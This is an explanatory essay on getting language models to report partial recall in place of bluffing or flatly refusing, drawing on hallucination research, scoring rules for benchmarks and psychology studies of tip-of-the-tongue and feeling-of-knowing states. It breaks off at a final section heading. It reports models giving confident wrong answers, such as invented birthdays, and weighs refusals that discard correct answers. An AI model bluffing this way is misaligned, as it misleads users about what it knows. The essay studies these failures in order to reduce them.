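# Teaching language models to report partial recall instead of bluffing or refusing

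## Bluffing, refusing and the answer in between

Partial recall means having some usable information about an answer without being able to produce the answer in full. A person in this state may remember the first letter of a name, or feel sure they could pick it out of a list. Psychologists have long studied such states in people, above all the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which a word seems known and about to come. Language models seldom report anything similar. When asked for a fact they cannot produce, they usually give a confident wrong answer or reply that they do not know. Researchers have begun to examine whether models hold such partial information, whether they can be trained to report it, and how to check those reports.

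Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to reply only if it knew. On three separate attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

Each of those replies is a *bluff*, meaning a specific answer given with more confidence than the model's information supports. The model could instead have given a *refusal*, which here means declining to answer for lack of knowledge ("I don't know"), not for policy reasons. A model with some information about the date could also have reported partial recall by answering "Sometime in autumn, but I can't give the day". If true, that answer tells the user more than a refusal does, without giving them a wrong date. But the model needs some information to report, and DeepSeek-V3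 may have had none, since none of its three guesses fell in autumn.

### How a model produces an answer

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) defines a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens, which are words or other short strings of characters. In practice, the model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. Software then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Picking at random in proportion to the probabilities is called *sampling*, and it is why the same question can produce three different dates.

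Suppose a model is about to name the month of a birthday. It gives September, October and November a probability of 0.3 each and leaves 0.1 for the other nine months. Sampling picks one month, say October. If the model has no idea of the day, each day in October then gets a probability of about 1/31, so the probability of the full date is 0.3 × 1/31, or about 0.01. The user sees only "14 October". A program with access to the probabilities could read the useful information that the text leaves out, which is that the model puts 0.9 on autumn and almost nothing on any one day.

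Researchers can look for such information in token probabilities or in the model's *hidden activations*, the numbers that its layers compute as it turns the text into those probabilities. They can record these activations and train a small classifier to predict from them whether an answer will be right. *Internal confidence* is an estimate of certainty based on token probabilities, hidden activations or the agreement among repeated samples. *Stated confidence* is the certainty that the model expresses in its text, as in "I am 90% sure", and it need not match internal confidence.

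Training sets all these probabilities. In *pretraining*, an automatic procedure adjusts the model's parameters until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. In *fine-tuning*, the model then learns from a smaller set of examples of the behaviour developers want, such as questions paired with good answers. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. What the model learns at that stage therefore depends heavily on how the grader scores answers.

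### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence signal can be good in two different ways. *Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match actual accuracy. If a model is calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives a probability of 0.8 are correct. *Discrimination* is how well the signal separates right answers from wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

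The table shows how the two differ for a model that answers ten questions and gets six right. The first row is an example from *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026).

| Confidence in the ten answers | Calibrated? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 for every answer | Yes | 0.5 |
| 0.9 for the six right answers, 0.8 for the four wrong ones | No | 1 |
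| 0.8 for five answers (four right), 0.4 for the other five (two right) | Yes | 0.71 |

A constant confidence of 0.6 is accurate on average but doesn't help a user decide which answer to trust. The signal in the second row is badly overconfident about the wrong answers, but a user who learned to discard everything below 0.85 would avoid all of them. The last row is closer to real models. Its six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, the wrong answer in 2, and the other 10 are ties. Counting each tie as half gives (12 + 5)/24, or 0.71.

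### Why training favours the extremes

Part of the problem starts in pretraining. Kalai and colleagues compare producing valid statements with the simpler task of sorting valid statements from invalid ones, which any language model can do if we treat the statements it gives a high probability as valid. They prove that a model's rate of false statements is at least about twice its error rate as a sorter, less correction terms that are small when each question has many possible wrong answers and the model is calibrated. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, a model can't sort reliably unless the fact was in the training text. So if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

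This would not matter much if later training taught models to refuse where they are unsure, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the way developers test models discourages refusing. Most benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) give one point for a right answer and zero otherwise. If the model's best guess has probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average and refusing earns 0, so guessing has the higher average score whenever there is any chance of being right. Of two models with the same knowledge, the one that always guesses will rank above the one that admits uncertainty. The researchers checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives some, but its rubric may still score an honest refusal lower than a passable answer with invented details.

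Reporting partial recall scores no better than refusing here. In the birthday example, the model's best guess at the full date has about a 0.01 probability of being correct, so bluffing scores about 0.01 points on average. "Sometime in autumn" is very probably true but scores nothing, because a correct answer must give the day.

The proof shows which behavior scores best under a given scoring rule, but it does not establish how much of any particular model's bluffing comes from that rule. Developers use many kinds of feedback besides benchmark scores. Older OpenAI results that Kalai and colleagues reprint provide some supporting evidence. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

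The paper proposes penalizing errors and stating the penalty in the question. The instructions would set a confidence threshold *t* and tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. With *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (the paper's text prints 2, but the formula gives 3). The penalty is 1 point with *t* = 0.5 and 9 points with *t* = 0.9.

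With this penalty, answering has a positive expected score only when the model's probability of being right is above the threshold. At *t* = 0.75, a model that is 80% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points if it answers, so it should answer. At 60%, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should refuse. At 75%, answering and refusing have the same expected score. The birthday bluff, which has a 0.01 probability of being right, now has an expected score of nearly −3.

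Kalai and colleagues want these thresholds in the mainstream benchmarks that developers compete on, because a few specialised hallucination tests would not outweigh the other benchmarks. They also insist that the threshold be stated, so that models can adapt to it. If the penalty for an error is hidden, a cautious model and a bold one are each best for some purposes, and no ranking is fair to both.

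*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a factual benchmark that already penalizes errors. It tests models without search access on 6,000 short questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident. A right answer counts +1, a wrong answer −1 and a refusal 0, and the final score is the average multiplied by 100. This is Kalai and colleagues' scheme with *t* = 0.5, although the prompt does not state the value of *t*.

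The results from late 2025 show how much such a penalty changes the ranking. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, answered 39% of the questions correctly, one of the two best results. But it gave wrong answers to 81% of the rest, or about 49 of every 100 questions, which brought its score to about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus answered only 36% correctly but came first, with a score of 4.8. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a program that refused every question would have come fourth. Those models are now old, but their results still show that a penalty for errors can replace a reward for bluffing with a reward for saying nothing.

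Jackson and colleagues have a category for answers that are accurate but not detailed enough. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8, and the grader marks "25" as partially correct, which earns 0 points, the same as a refusal. A model should therefore answer 24.8 if it gives that figure a probability of 0.6, but at 0.4 it gains nothing by answering "25" instead of "I don't know". Some researchers have devised scores that do credit less precise answers, and others reward models during training for stating their confidence accurately. Kalai and colleagues concede that the categories of right, wrong and "I don't know" are incomplete.

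### The case for expressing uncertainty

Training models to refuse more would reduce errors, but Yona and colleagues, at Google Research and Tel Aviv University, argue that it would also discard too many right answers, because models are poor at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. In the studies they review, AUROC, which measures this ability, mostly lies between 0.70 and 0.85 for factual questions. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. Withholding its least confident answers until the error rate fell to 5% also discarded 52% of its right answers, or about 39 of the 75 it would have got right in every 100 questions. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it fell below 5% only at 0.95 or above.

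The last row of the table above shows the same effect on a small scale. Refusing to give the five answers with a confidence of 0.4 lowers the share of errors among the answers given from 40% to 20%, but it also loses two of the six correct answers.

The 52% figure comes from simulated data shaped to resemble a published calibration plot, not from measurements of a real model. A different spread of confidence with the same AUROC would give a different figure. Several of the AUROC values also come from models as old as GPT-4. Yona and colleagues conjecture that models may never separate truth from error well enough. They acknowledge the opposing view, that the information is in the hidden activations and better methods will extract it, but doubt that it holds for rare facts. Even so, as long as models separate truth from error imperfectly, using refusal to reduce errors also reduces the number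 of right answers.

Yona and colleagues propose counting only *confident* errors as hallucinations. Suppose a well-calibrated model has an internal confidence of 0.6 in each of a group of answers. A strict policy against errors would refuse the whole group and lose the 60% that are right. If the model gives the answers and marks them as uncertain, the user keeps the right ones and is warned that some may be wrong. This requires the model's stated confidence to match its internal confidence for each answer. "I am uncertain" should mean that the model would quite likely give a conflicting answer if asked again. They think this is more achievable than eliminating errors, because it depends only on matching the model's text to its internal state, which can be measured even when the truth can't be.

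Yona and colleagues discuss several limits to this approach. A model that is confident but wrong will still mislead users, even if it reports its confidence faithfully. If a model hedges every answer equally, users can't tell which answers to doubt. A model may also learn to hedge in response to superficial cues, such as a rare name in the question, rather than its own uncertainty. Fine-tuning is difficult because the examples are fixed in advance, while knowledge differs between models and changes during training. Training a model to say "I don't know" about a fact it knows teaches it false uncertainty. A commercial objection is that users prefer decisive answers, to which Yona and colleagues reply that a hedge can be limited to a single date or line of code.

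Most of this argument is about attaching a degree of confidence to a complete answer. For the birthday, that would produce something like "14 October, but I am only 1% sure", which is honest but almost useless. Kalai and colleagues make fun of a similar sentence. A report of partial recall also changes the content of the answer. It lowers the *granularity*, or level of detail, from the day to the season, which raises the claim's probability from 0.01 to 0.9. Kalai and colleagues come close to this when they describe the ideal behaviour under a threshold as giving the most useful response in which the model is at least *t* confident. With *t* = 0.75, "sometime in autumn" would qualify, but no single date would. The grader would still have to give the vaguer answer some credit.

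### What developers ask of an unsure model

OpenAI sets out how it wants its models to behave in a public document, the Model Spec. The current version, dated 29 October 2026, rests on five values, as OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of them is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about. OpenAI had already added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits" in an August revision, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

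The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) already listed expressing uncertainty as one way to reduce the impact of errors. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new text close to the old one in philosophy and practice. On a plain reading, the value of honesty rules out bluffing about the birthday. It also counts against a flat "I don't know" from a model that has good grounds for naming the season, because that reply misrepresents what the model knows.

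Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has a comparable document, which it calls a constitution and rewrote in January 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*, describes its purpose as teaching the model how to think and not just what to do. This general description does not settle what Claude should do when it recalls only part of an answer.

In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. It treats truthfulness as a default that only an explicit instruction can override, and expects reliability to depend increasingly on skills such as communicating uncertainty well. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI models on 596 prompts covering the text-based parts of the Spec. Overall compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, but these totals combine everything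 from tone to safety, so they are a poor measure of how often an unsure model bluffs. OpenAI lists calibrated expression of uncertainty among the behaviours that often need their own training techniques.

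## Feeling of knowing and tip-of-the-tongue states in people

People often report partial recall, which language models seldom do. In *Introduction and History of Research on Tip-of-the-Tongue States*, Cleary and Schwartz (2025) describe how one of them boarded a plane and saw a famous actor across the aisle. He could list several of the actor's films, including *The Godfather*, and the name of a character, but not the actor's own name. He was sure he knew it, and eventually he remembered that it was Robert Duvall. Since the 1960s, psychologists have tested whether such judgments turn out to be correct, and researchers need to do the same with a model's reports of partial recall.

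### Definitions

A *feeling of knowing* is a person's judgment that they would recognise an answer they can't currently recall. *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging* (Pournaghdali, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a review of memory research, gives the example of someone who can't recall the name of the highest mountain in South America, Aconcagua, and estimates how likely they are to pick it out of a list of tall mountains. Because the judgment is a prediction, a multiple-choice question can show whether it was right.

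In a *tip-of-the-tongue state*, a person can't produce a word but feels that they know it and are about to recall it. Koriat and Lieblich (1974) place the state midway between having a word ready and feeling that it is totally inaccessible. Cleary and Schwartz stress that the feeling is part of the definition, because without it the person has merely failed to recall a word. In *A Review of the Tip-of-the-Tongue Experience*, Alan Brown (1991) reports that people have the experience about once a week, often for proper names, and find the word during it about half the time.

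The two states overlap, but a feeling of knowing predicts recognition, while a tip-of-the-tongue state is a sense that recall is close. Someone may be certain that they would recognise the name "Aconcagua" without feeling that they are about to recall it. A conference abstract, *Feeling of Knowing and Retrieval Failure* (2010), reports that being unable to recall something one knows is distinct from the tip-of-the-tongue state and more common.

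Feeling-of-knowing and tip-of-the-tongue states both differ from confidence in a complete answer already given, such as "14 October, and I am 90% sure". They also differ from ignorance, where a person has no answer and does not expect to recognise one.

| State | Answer produced? | What the person judges | How to check the judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling of knowing | No | "I would recognise it" | Offer the answer among alternatives |
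| Tip-of-the-tongue state | No | "I know it and it is about to come" | Wait for recall, then offer the answer among alternatives |
| Confidence in an answer | Yes | "This is right" | Mark the answer |
| Ignorance | No | "I would not recognise it" | Offer the answer among alternatives and look for chance performance |

These definitions assume that memory can hold an answer that a person cannot produce. Endel Tulving and Zena Pearlstone showed this in 1966 with lists of words that belonged to categories. Participants who saw the category names during the recall test recalled more words than those who had studied the same kinds of lists but did not see the names. The second group had presumably stored just as many words but could not recall all of them without the names.

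Tulving and Pearlstone distinguished *available* from *accessible* information. Information is available if some hint can bring it out, and accessible if a person can recall it on request without a hint. The hint might be a category name or a first letter, which researchers have since tried on language models too. In these terms, a person with a feeling of knowing judges that an answer is available even though it is not accessible.

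### Hart's test of the feeling of knowing

The psychologist J. T. Hart devised the standard way to check that judgment. Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, reports two experiments, with 22 and 16 people. The procedure has three steps:

1. The person tries to recall the answers to a series of questions.
2. For each answer that does not come, the person judges whether they would recognise it.
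3. The person takes a recognition test on the answers they failed to recall. In an example from Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984), the choices for a question about the solar system are Pluto, Venus, Earth and Jupiter.

The researcher then compares how often people recognise the answer after "yes" and "no" judgments. If the judgments were unrelated to memory, the two rates would be about the same. Hart found that people could predict their own successes and failures, and concluded that the feeling was a relatively accurate indicator of what was in memory.

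An invented example shows how to score such a test. Suppose a person fails to recall 20 answers, then says she feels she knows ten of them and doesn't know the other ten. On a test with four choices per question, she recognises seven of the first ten (70%) and four of the second ten (40%). Guessing alone would give about 25%, so if the 40% held up over many questions, some of the answers she thought she didn't know would have been in her memory.

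Psychologists usually summarise such results with *gamma*, a statistic that compares each recognised answer with each unrecognised one. In 7 × 6 = 42 pairs, the recognised answer got a "yes" and the unrecognised one got a "no". In 4 × 3 = 12 pairs, the reverse was true. Gamma ignores ties, so it equals (42 − 12)/(42 + 12), or 0.56, on a scale where 0 is chance. AUROC, which counts ties, is 0.65 for the same data. Its chance level is 0.5, so a gamma score for people can't be compared directly with an AUROC score for models.

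By the early 1980s many experiments had confirmed Hart's result, both for general knowledge and for newly learned material, but the effect was almost always modest. People failed to recognise many answers they had expected to recognise, and recognised many they had not expected to.

The accuracy of the feeling also depends on how well the person learned the material. Pournaghdali, Cheng and colleagues describe an experiment in which younger and older adults studied 60 pairs of items, some of them repeatedly. Younger adults tested after seven days and older adults tested after two days predicted recognition about equally well. Older adults tested after 30 minutes did better than both. This suggests that the feeling is least informative when memory is weakest, which is when a person would most need it.

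Nelson and colleagues also found that people searched their memory longer before giving up when their feeling of knowing was stronger, but only on questions they left blank. On questions where they guessed wrong, the relation disappeared or even reversed. This complicates applying Hart's method to language models, because a model that lacks an answer usually produces a wrong one instead of leaving a blank.

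### Brown and McNeill's rare words

Hart asked people whether they would recognise an answer, but not what they already knew about it. A year later, Roger Brown and McNeill (1966) studied that partial information directly in *The "Tip of the Tongue" Phenomenon*. They read 56 Harvard and Radcliffe students the dictionary definitions of 49 rare words, such as *apse*, *nepotism* and *sampan*. They chose words that the students would probably recognise but might not be able to produce.

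Students who knew the word at once, or had no idea, simply waited. Those who felt sure they knew the word and were about to recall it raised their hands and filled in a response sheet. They had to guess the word's first letter and number of syllables, and could also list other words that came to mind, sorted into those with a similar sound and those with a similar meaning. The experimenters then read out the target word, and each student marked whether it was the one they had been looking for.

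The students reported 360 tip-of-the-tongue states. Brown and McNeill could score the 233 in which the student either recognised the target or recalled the word they had been seeking, even if it was not the target. As a baseline, Brown and McNeill used the words that students had listed as similar in meaning, since the students had not chosen these for their sound.

| Source of the information | First letter correct | Number of syllables correct |
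|---|---|---|
| Direct guesses | 57% | 57% |
| Words listed as similar in sound | 49% | 48% |
| Words listed as similar in meaning (baseline) | 8% | 20% |

For *sampan*, a flat-bottomed boat, students offered *Saipan*, *Siam* and *sarong* as similar in sound, and *barge* and *houseboat* as similar in meaning. The 57% for first letters is somewhat uncertain, because counts elsewhere in Brown and McNeill's paper add up to 117 correct guesses out of 233, or 50%, but both figures are far above the baseline.

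Students who came closer to recalling the word also knew more about it. Those who only recognised the target when they heard it had guessed 42% of first letters correctly, compared with 56% for those who recalled the target before the experimenters read it out and 66% for those who had been seeking a different word and recalled it. The 56% is especially useful evidence because those students produced the target unaided, whereas some who only recognised it may have persuaded themselves that it was the word they had in mind.

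Brown and McNeill call such knowledge *generic recall* because it picks out a class of words rather than a single word. A student who knows that the word has two syllables and begins with *s* has narrowed the possibilities. These students were trying to produce the exact word, but people can also choose to give a coarser answer when they are unsure of the details.

Brown and McNeill also questioned recognition as a test of memory. Suppose a student trying to recall *sextant* has stored only its meaning, its first and last letters and its number of syllables. The student would "recognise" *sextant* on hearing it, because the word fits everything in memory, but an invented word such as *saktint* would fit equally well. Brown and McNeill did not try invented words. They thought the missing letters were usually in memory but faint, because students sometimes recalled the whole word without help.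 Even so, if the wrong options in a recognition test don't match the fragments a person remembers, the person can choose correctly without knowing the full answer.

### Whether the feeling makes partial information more accurate

Cleary and Schwartz identify several weaknesses in the 1966 experiment. The students sat in one room and could see who else had raised a hand, which may have influenced how many states they reported. Students who said they knew the word did not have to write it down before the experimenters read it out. Most seriously, Brown and McNeill collected no guesses from students who had failed to recall the word but were not in a tip-of-the-tongue state. Without those guesses, we cannot tell whether the feeling indicates special access to the word. People might guess some first letters correctly whenever they fail to recall a word, particularly if they choose common letters.

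Koriat and Lieblich made the missing comparison by asking people for partial information both when they were in a tip-of-the-tongue state and when they were not. They distinguished four kinds of tip-of-the-tongue state and three kinds of "don't know" response. People gave more correct partial information in tip-of-the-tongue states, which supported Brown and McNeill's view.

Huebert, McNeely-White and Cleary challenged this conclusion in 2023. As Cleary and Schwartz explain, most earlier studies had divided the number of correct partial answers by the total number of questions, including those for which the person offered no partial answer. The 2023 study instead divided it by the number of partial answers people offered. By that measure, partial information was about as accurate outside the tip-of-the-tongue state as inside it.

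A made-up example shows how both results can be true. Suppose people are in a tip-of-the-tongue state for 100 questions, offer a first letter for 60 of them and get 24 right. For another 100 questions they are not in that state, offer a letter for only 20 and get 8 right. They give the correct letter for 24% of all questions in the state and 8% outside it, but 40% of the letters they offer are correct in both cases. In this example, the feeling made people more likely to offer a letter, but no more likely to be right when they did.

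This weakens the common idea that the feeling arises because people have retrieved part of the word, although it does not explain away Brown and McNeill's figures, since their students had to guess a first letter in every tip-of-the-tongue state. Cleary and Schwartz favour the view that the feeling comes first and prompts people to generate possible letters. Researchers separately dispute what the feeling is based on, and familiarity with the question is one of the main candidates.

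The choice of denominator also matters for language models. A model that learned to offer more fragments would give more correct ones, even if the proportion that were correct stayed the same or fell.

### Removing response bias

A tip-of-the-tongue state could still be informative if it predicted recognition of the whole answer. But comparing how often people accept the correct name with and without the feeling can also mislead. Many experiments show people one name at a time and ask whether it is correct. If the feeling makes people more willing to accept any name, they will accept more of the correct names without knowing more.

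Suppose that people in a tip-of-the-tongue state accept 80% of correct names and 60% of incorrect ones, while people outside it accept 40% of correct names and 20% of incorrect ones. If half of the names are correct, both groups make the right decision 60% of the time, even though people in the state accept twice as many correct names. Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell correct names from incorrect ones from the readiness to say "yes". It measures that ability with *d′*, which is calculated by converting both acceptance rates to positions on a normal curve and subtracting the position for incorrect names from the position for correct ones. In this example *d′* is about 0.59 both inside and outside the state, so the state has changed only people's readiness to accept a name.

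People also differ in how readily they report the feeling. Some report a tip-of-the-tongue state when the answer seems only faintly familiar, while others wait until they can almost hear the word. Pournaghdali, Schwartz and Soto (2021), in *Investigating metacognitive sensitivity of tip-of-the-tongue states and feeling-of-knowing judgments*, argue that most evidence for the accuracy of both states fails to separate this readiness from people's actual ability to tell which answers they know.

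To separate them, the researchers used a statistical model called general recognition theory. It assumes that each trial has two hidden quantities, the strength of the feeling and the strength of the evidence that an offered answer is right or wrong. The model estimates these separately from the thresholds at which people report a feeling or accept an answer. They could then calculate how well people told correct answers from incorrect ones at each strength of feeling.

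Participants tried to answer general-knowledge questions. When recall failed, they reported on their tip-of-the-tongue states and feelings of knowing and took a recognition test. Both states predicted recognition after the correction for bias, with better recognition when the feeling was stronger. But people still recognised answers at a rate above chance when they reported neither state. The absence of a feeling is therefore weak evidence that a person has no usable information, even when they say "I have no idea". *A Detection Theory Analysis of the Relation of Tip-of-the-Tongue States*, a 2025 preprint by the same researchers, also examines the relation between the two states and recognition.

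Their other 2025 paper, *Tip-of-the-Tongue and Feeling-of-Knowing Experiences Enhance Metacognitive Sensitivity*, is about confidence after the recognition test. In the first experiment, 70 students saw 400 photographs of celebrities and tried to type each person's last name. When they failed, they said whether they were in a tip-of-the-tongue state and whether their feeling of knowing was high or low. They then saw the photograph again with a name, decided whether the name was correct and rated their confidence in that decision from 1 to 4.

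The students also saw 200 photographs of people who were not famous. Because nobody could know these names, the trials measured how often students reported a feeling when there was nothing to remember. A second experiment, with 47 students, used 400 general-knowledge questions and 200 questions without an answer, such as one about the author of a nonexistent novel.

With faces, average confidence in the recognition decision was 3.08 after a tip-of-the-tongue state and 1.48 without one. With general knowledge, the averages were 2.90 and 1.76. Confidence differed similarly between high and low feelings of knowing. More importantly, confidence ratings were better at separating right decisions from wrong ones when the earlier feeling was stronger. At the weakest level of feeling, the ratings did no better than chance, but they rose above chance well before the point where an ideal observer would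 have reported either state.

These results show an association but do not establish its cause. The feeling may lead people to search harder and so find better evidence, or it may make them attend more closely to the evidence they have. The researchers also excluded participants who scored below 51% on the recognition test, which removed 4 of the 76 students in the first experiment and 13 of 64 in the second. The findings therefore apply to people who could recognise at least some of the answers.

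### "I don't remember" and "I don't know"

In everyday language, people distinguish two kinds of recall failure. *I don't remember vs. I don't know*, by Jennifer Coane and Sharda Umanath, treats the two phrases as reports of different mental states. A person who says "I don't remember the capital of Mongolia" implies that they once knew it but can't recall it now, while "I don't know" implies that the answer isn't in their memory. In Tulving and Pearlstone's terms, the information is inaccessible in the first case and unavailable in the second.

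The distinction fits a more positive view of the tip-of-the-tongue state. In *The Tip-of-the-Tongue State as a Form of Access to Information*, Cleary and colleagues (2021) note that the state, traditionally treated by psychologists as a failure of recall, could also count as a kind of success because it may indicate that something is in memory. "I don't remember" likewise suggests to a listener that something may be in the speaker's memory, though it gives less sense that the speaker is about to recall it.

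Someone who doesn't remember may benefit from a hint, a list of options or more time, while someone who doesn't know needs to be told the answer. Hart's procedure can check whether a speaker uses "I don't remember" and "I don't know" accurately. If they do, they should recognise more answers after the first phrase than after the second. The same check would work for a language model, whose usual refusal, "I don't know", does not distinguish between the two cases.

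### How people voice these states

In conversation, people also convey their state of knowledge through timing and tone. Vicki Smith and Herbert Clark studied this in 1993 by adapting Hart's procedure to conversation. They asked people factual questions aloud and recorded the replies, then had the same people rate their feeling of knowing and take a recognition test.

When people gave an answer, they replied more slowly, with a rising intonation and hedges such as "I guess", if their feeling of knowing was weaker. When they gave no answer, they took longer to give up if the feeling was stronger, presumably because they were still searching. Those with a stronger feeling were also more likely to say "I can't remember" than "I don't know", so their choice of phrase gave some indication of whether they would recognise the answer.

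In 1995 Susan Brennan and Maurice Williams tested whether listeners pick up these signals. They repeated Smith and Clark's experiment, then played the recorded replies to other people, who judged how likely each speaker was to know the answer. Listeners gave lower ratings to answers that came after a long pause or with a rising intonation. When the speaker gave no answer, listeners gave higher ratings after a long pause. In both cases, the effect of the pause matched the pattern in the speakers' own feelings of knowing. When Brennan and Williams edited recordings to change the length of the pause, the ratings changed accordingly, which shows that listeners were responding to the pause itself.

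More recent work links such signals to accuracy as well as to the speaker's feelings. *The sound of accurate recognition memory decisions* (2025) examined how people sounded when they reported whether they recognised something. How soon they began to speak and how fast they spoke predicted whether they were right, even after controlling for their confidence ratings. Pitch and loudness were also informative, but added nothing beyond speed and timing. A speaker's voice can therefore carry information about memory that confidence ratings miss and that a transcript of the words alone would lose.

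## Familiarity with the question and access to the answer

A feeling of knowing predicts recognition better than chance, so it must depend on something related to the missing answer. A person might detect the answer itself in memory, or might only notice that the question sounds familiar. A feeling based on familiarity would often be right, because people tend to know more about things they come across often, but it would carry no information about the particular answer. Nelson and colleagues listed 12 possible mechanisms in 1984, according to *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics* (Koriat and Levy-Sadot, 2001). Most later experiments concern three of them.

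### Three accounts of the feeling

Hart's own explanation, *direct detection*, was that memory includes a monitor that registers whether an answer is stored, even when the person can't retrieve it. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, compares this to a computer's directory, which a user can check to see whether a file exists without opening it. On this account, the feeling is accurate because it depends directly on what is stored, and it should stay accurate even when the search goes wrong. Someone who insists that the capital of Australia is Sydney should still have a feeling that reflects whether "Canberra" is in memory.

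Lynne Reder proposed in 1987 that the feeling of knowing reflects how familiar a person is with the terms of the question. This is the *question familiarity* account, which psychologists usually call cue familiarity. On this account, the feeling arises quickly, before any search of memory, and helps the person decide whether a search is worth the effort.

In Asher Koriat's *accessibility* account, the feeling of knowing comes from searching for the answer. The search brings fragments to mind, such as a letter, a related name or the place where one learned the answer. The more fragments come to mind, and the more easily they come, the stronger the feeling. Koriat adds that people can't directly tell right fragments from wrong ones, so both kinds should strengthen the feeling, whereas an older idea held that it depends on recalling correct parts of the answer.

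| Account | What should strengthen the feeling | When the feeling should mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Direct detection | Better learning of the answer | Rarely, even when the search goes wrong |
| Question familiarity | Earlier exposure to the question's terms | When the terms are familiar but the answer is not in memory |
| Accessibility | More partial information, right or wrong | When most of what comes to mind is wrong |

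### Familiar problems with unknown answers

Reder and Ritter, in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?* (1992), tested the question familiarity account with arithmetic. They repeatedly showed people two-digit problems, such as 23 × 27, so that people gradually memorized some of the answers. Each time, the person had 850 milliseconds to decide whether to retrieve the answer from memory or calculate it. The deadline was meant to be too short for retrieving the answer first. The person then had 1.4 seconds to begin answering if they chose to retrieve, or 20 seconds if they chose to calculate. Correct retrievals earned much more than correct calculations.

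People usually chose well. But Reder and Ritter varied how often people saw whole problems separately from how often they saw the parts, and the choice to retrieve followed exposure to the parts more closely than knowledge of the answer. This was clearest when an old problem appeared with a new operator. Someone who had practised 25 + 39 might now see 25 × 39, whose answer they had never learned. People were just as likely to think they knew the answers to these altered problems as to the originals.

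The accessibility account could still explain this result if people mistook the altered problem for the original and began to recall the original's answer. *To Calculate or Not to Calculate* (Schunn, Reder and colleagues, 1997) describes an experiment designed to rule this out. A quarter of the trials used problems that people answered on only two of every seven appearances. On the other five, the screen went blank as soon as the person had chosen to retrieve or calculate. People therefore became familiar with these problems but got little practice with the answers. If people based their choice on beginning to recall an answer, seeing a problem without answering it should not have affected that choice.

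Among the 20 people whose data the researchers analysed, each extra appearance of a problem made people more likely to choose to retrieve the answer, even after accounting for how often they had answered it. Once the researchers controlled for total time spent looking at a problem, people chose to retrieve about equally often for the special problems and the ordinary ones. Yet they knew the answers to only about 10% of the special problems, compared with 26% of the ordinary ones.

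However, these choices are an imperfect measure of conviction, because someone could choose to retrieve on a faint hunch. A correct retrieval earned 50 points and a correct calculation earned 5. Since people calculated correctly about 90% of the time, retrieving had the higher expected score whenever its chance of success was above roughly 9%. The incentive was the same for both kinds of problem, so it can't explain why people chose retrieval more often for familiar problems.

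### Familiar words in memory experiments

The arithmetic results concern a snap judgment made before any search. Schwartz and Metcalfe, in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, studied feelings that follow a failed search. People learned pairs of words and later had to recall the second word when shown the first. The researchers made some second words more memorable by having people generate them instead of reading them, and made half of the first words more familiar by having people rate their pleasantness beforehand.

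Generating the second word improved recall but did not change the feeling of knowing. Rating the first word strengthened the feeling but did not improve recall. Direct detection predicts the reverse, since a better-learned answer should be easier to detect and a familiar prompt should make no difference. However, in a further experiment that used general-knowledge questions and gave the extra exposure after the first attempt at recall, exposure to the answer strengthened the feeling as well.

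Metcalfe, Schwartz and Joaquim followed this up in 1993 by having people learn two lists of word pairs. If the first list contained *ocean–ladder*, the second might contain *ocean–candle*, which repeats the first word with a new partner, or *garden–candle*, which repeats neither word. People who learned two partners for *ocean* saw the prompt twice, but the earlier partner could interfere with recalling the later one. When people failed to recall a word from the second list, they reported stronger feelings of knowing if its prompt had also appeared in the first. Repeating the answers instead of the prompts did not strengthen the feeling. Across four experiments, the feeling never tracked how memorable the answers were.

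That is strong evidence against direct detection, but it doesn't fully separate the other two accounts. Koriat and Levy-Sadot point out that in one of the four experiments, repeating the prompt also led people to give more answers, both right and wrong. A familiar prompt may strengthen the feeling because it is familiar, because it brings more to mind, or both.

### Wrong letters also strengthen the feeling

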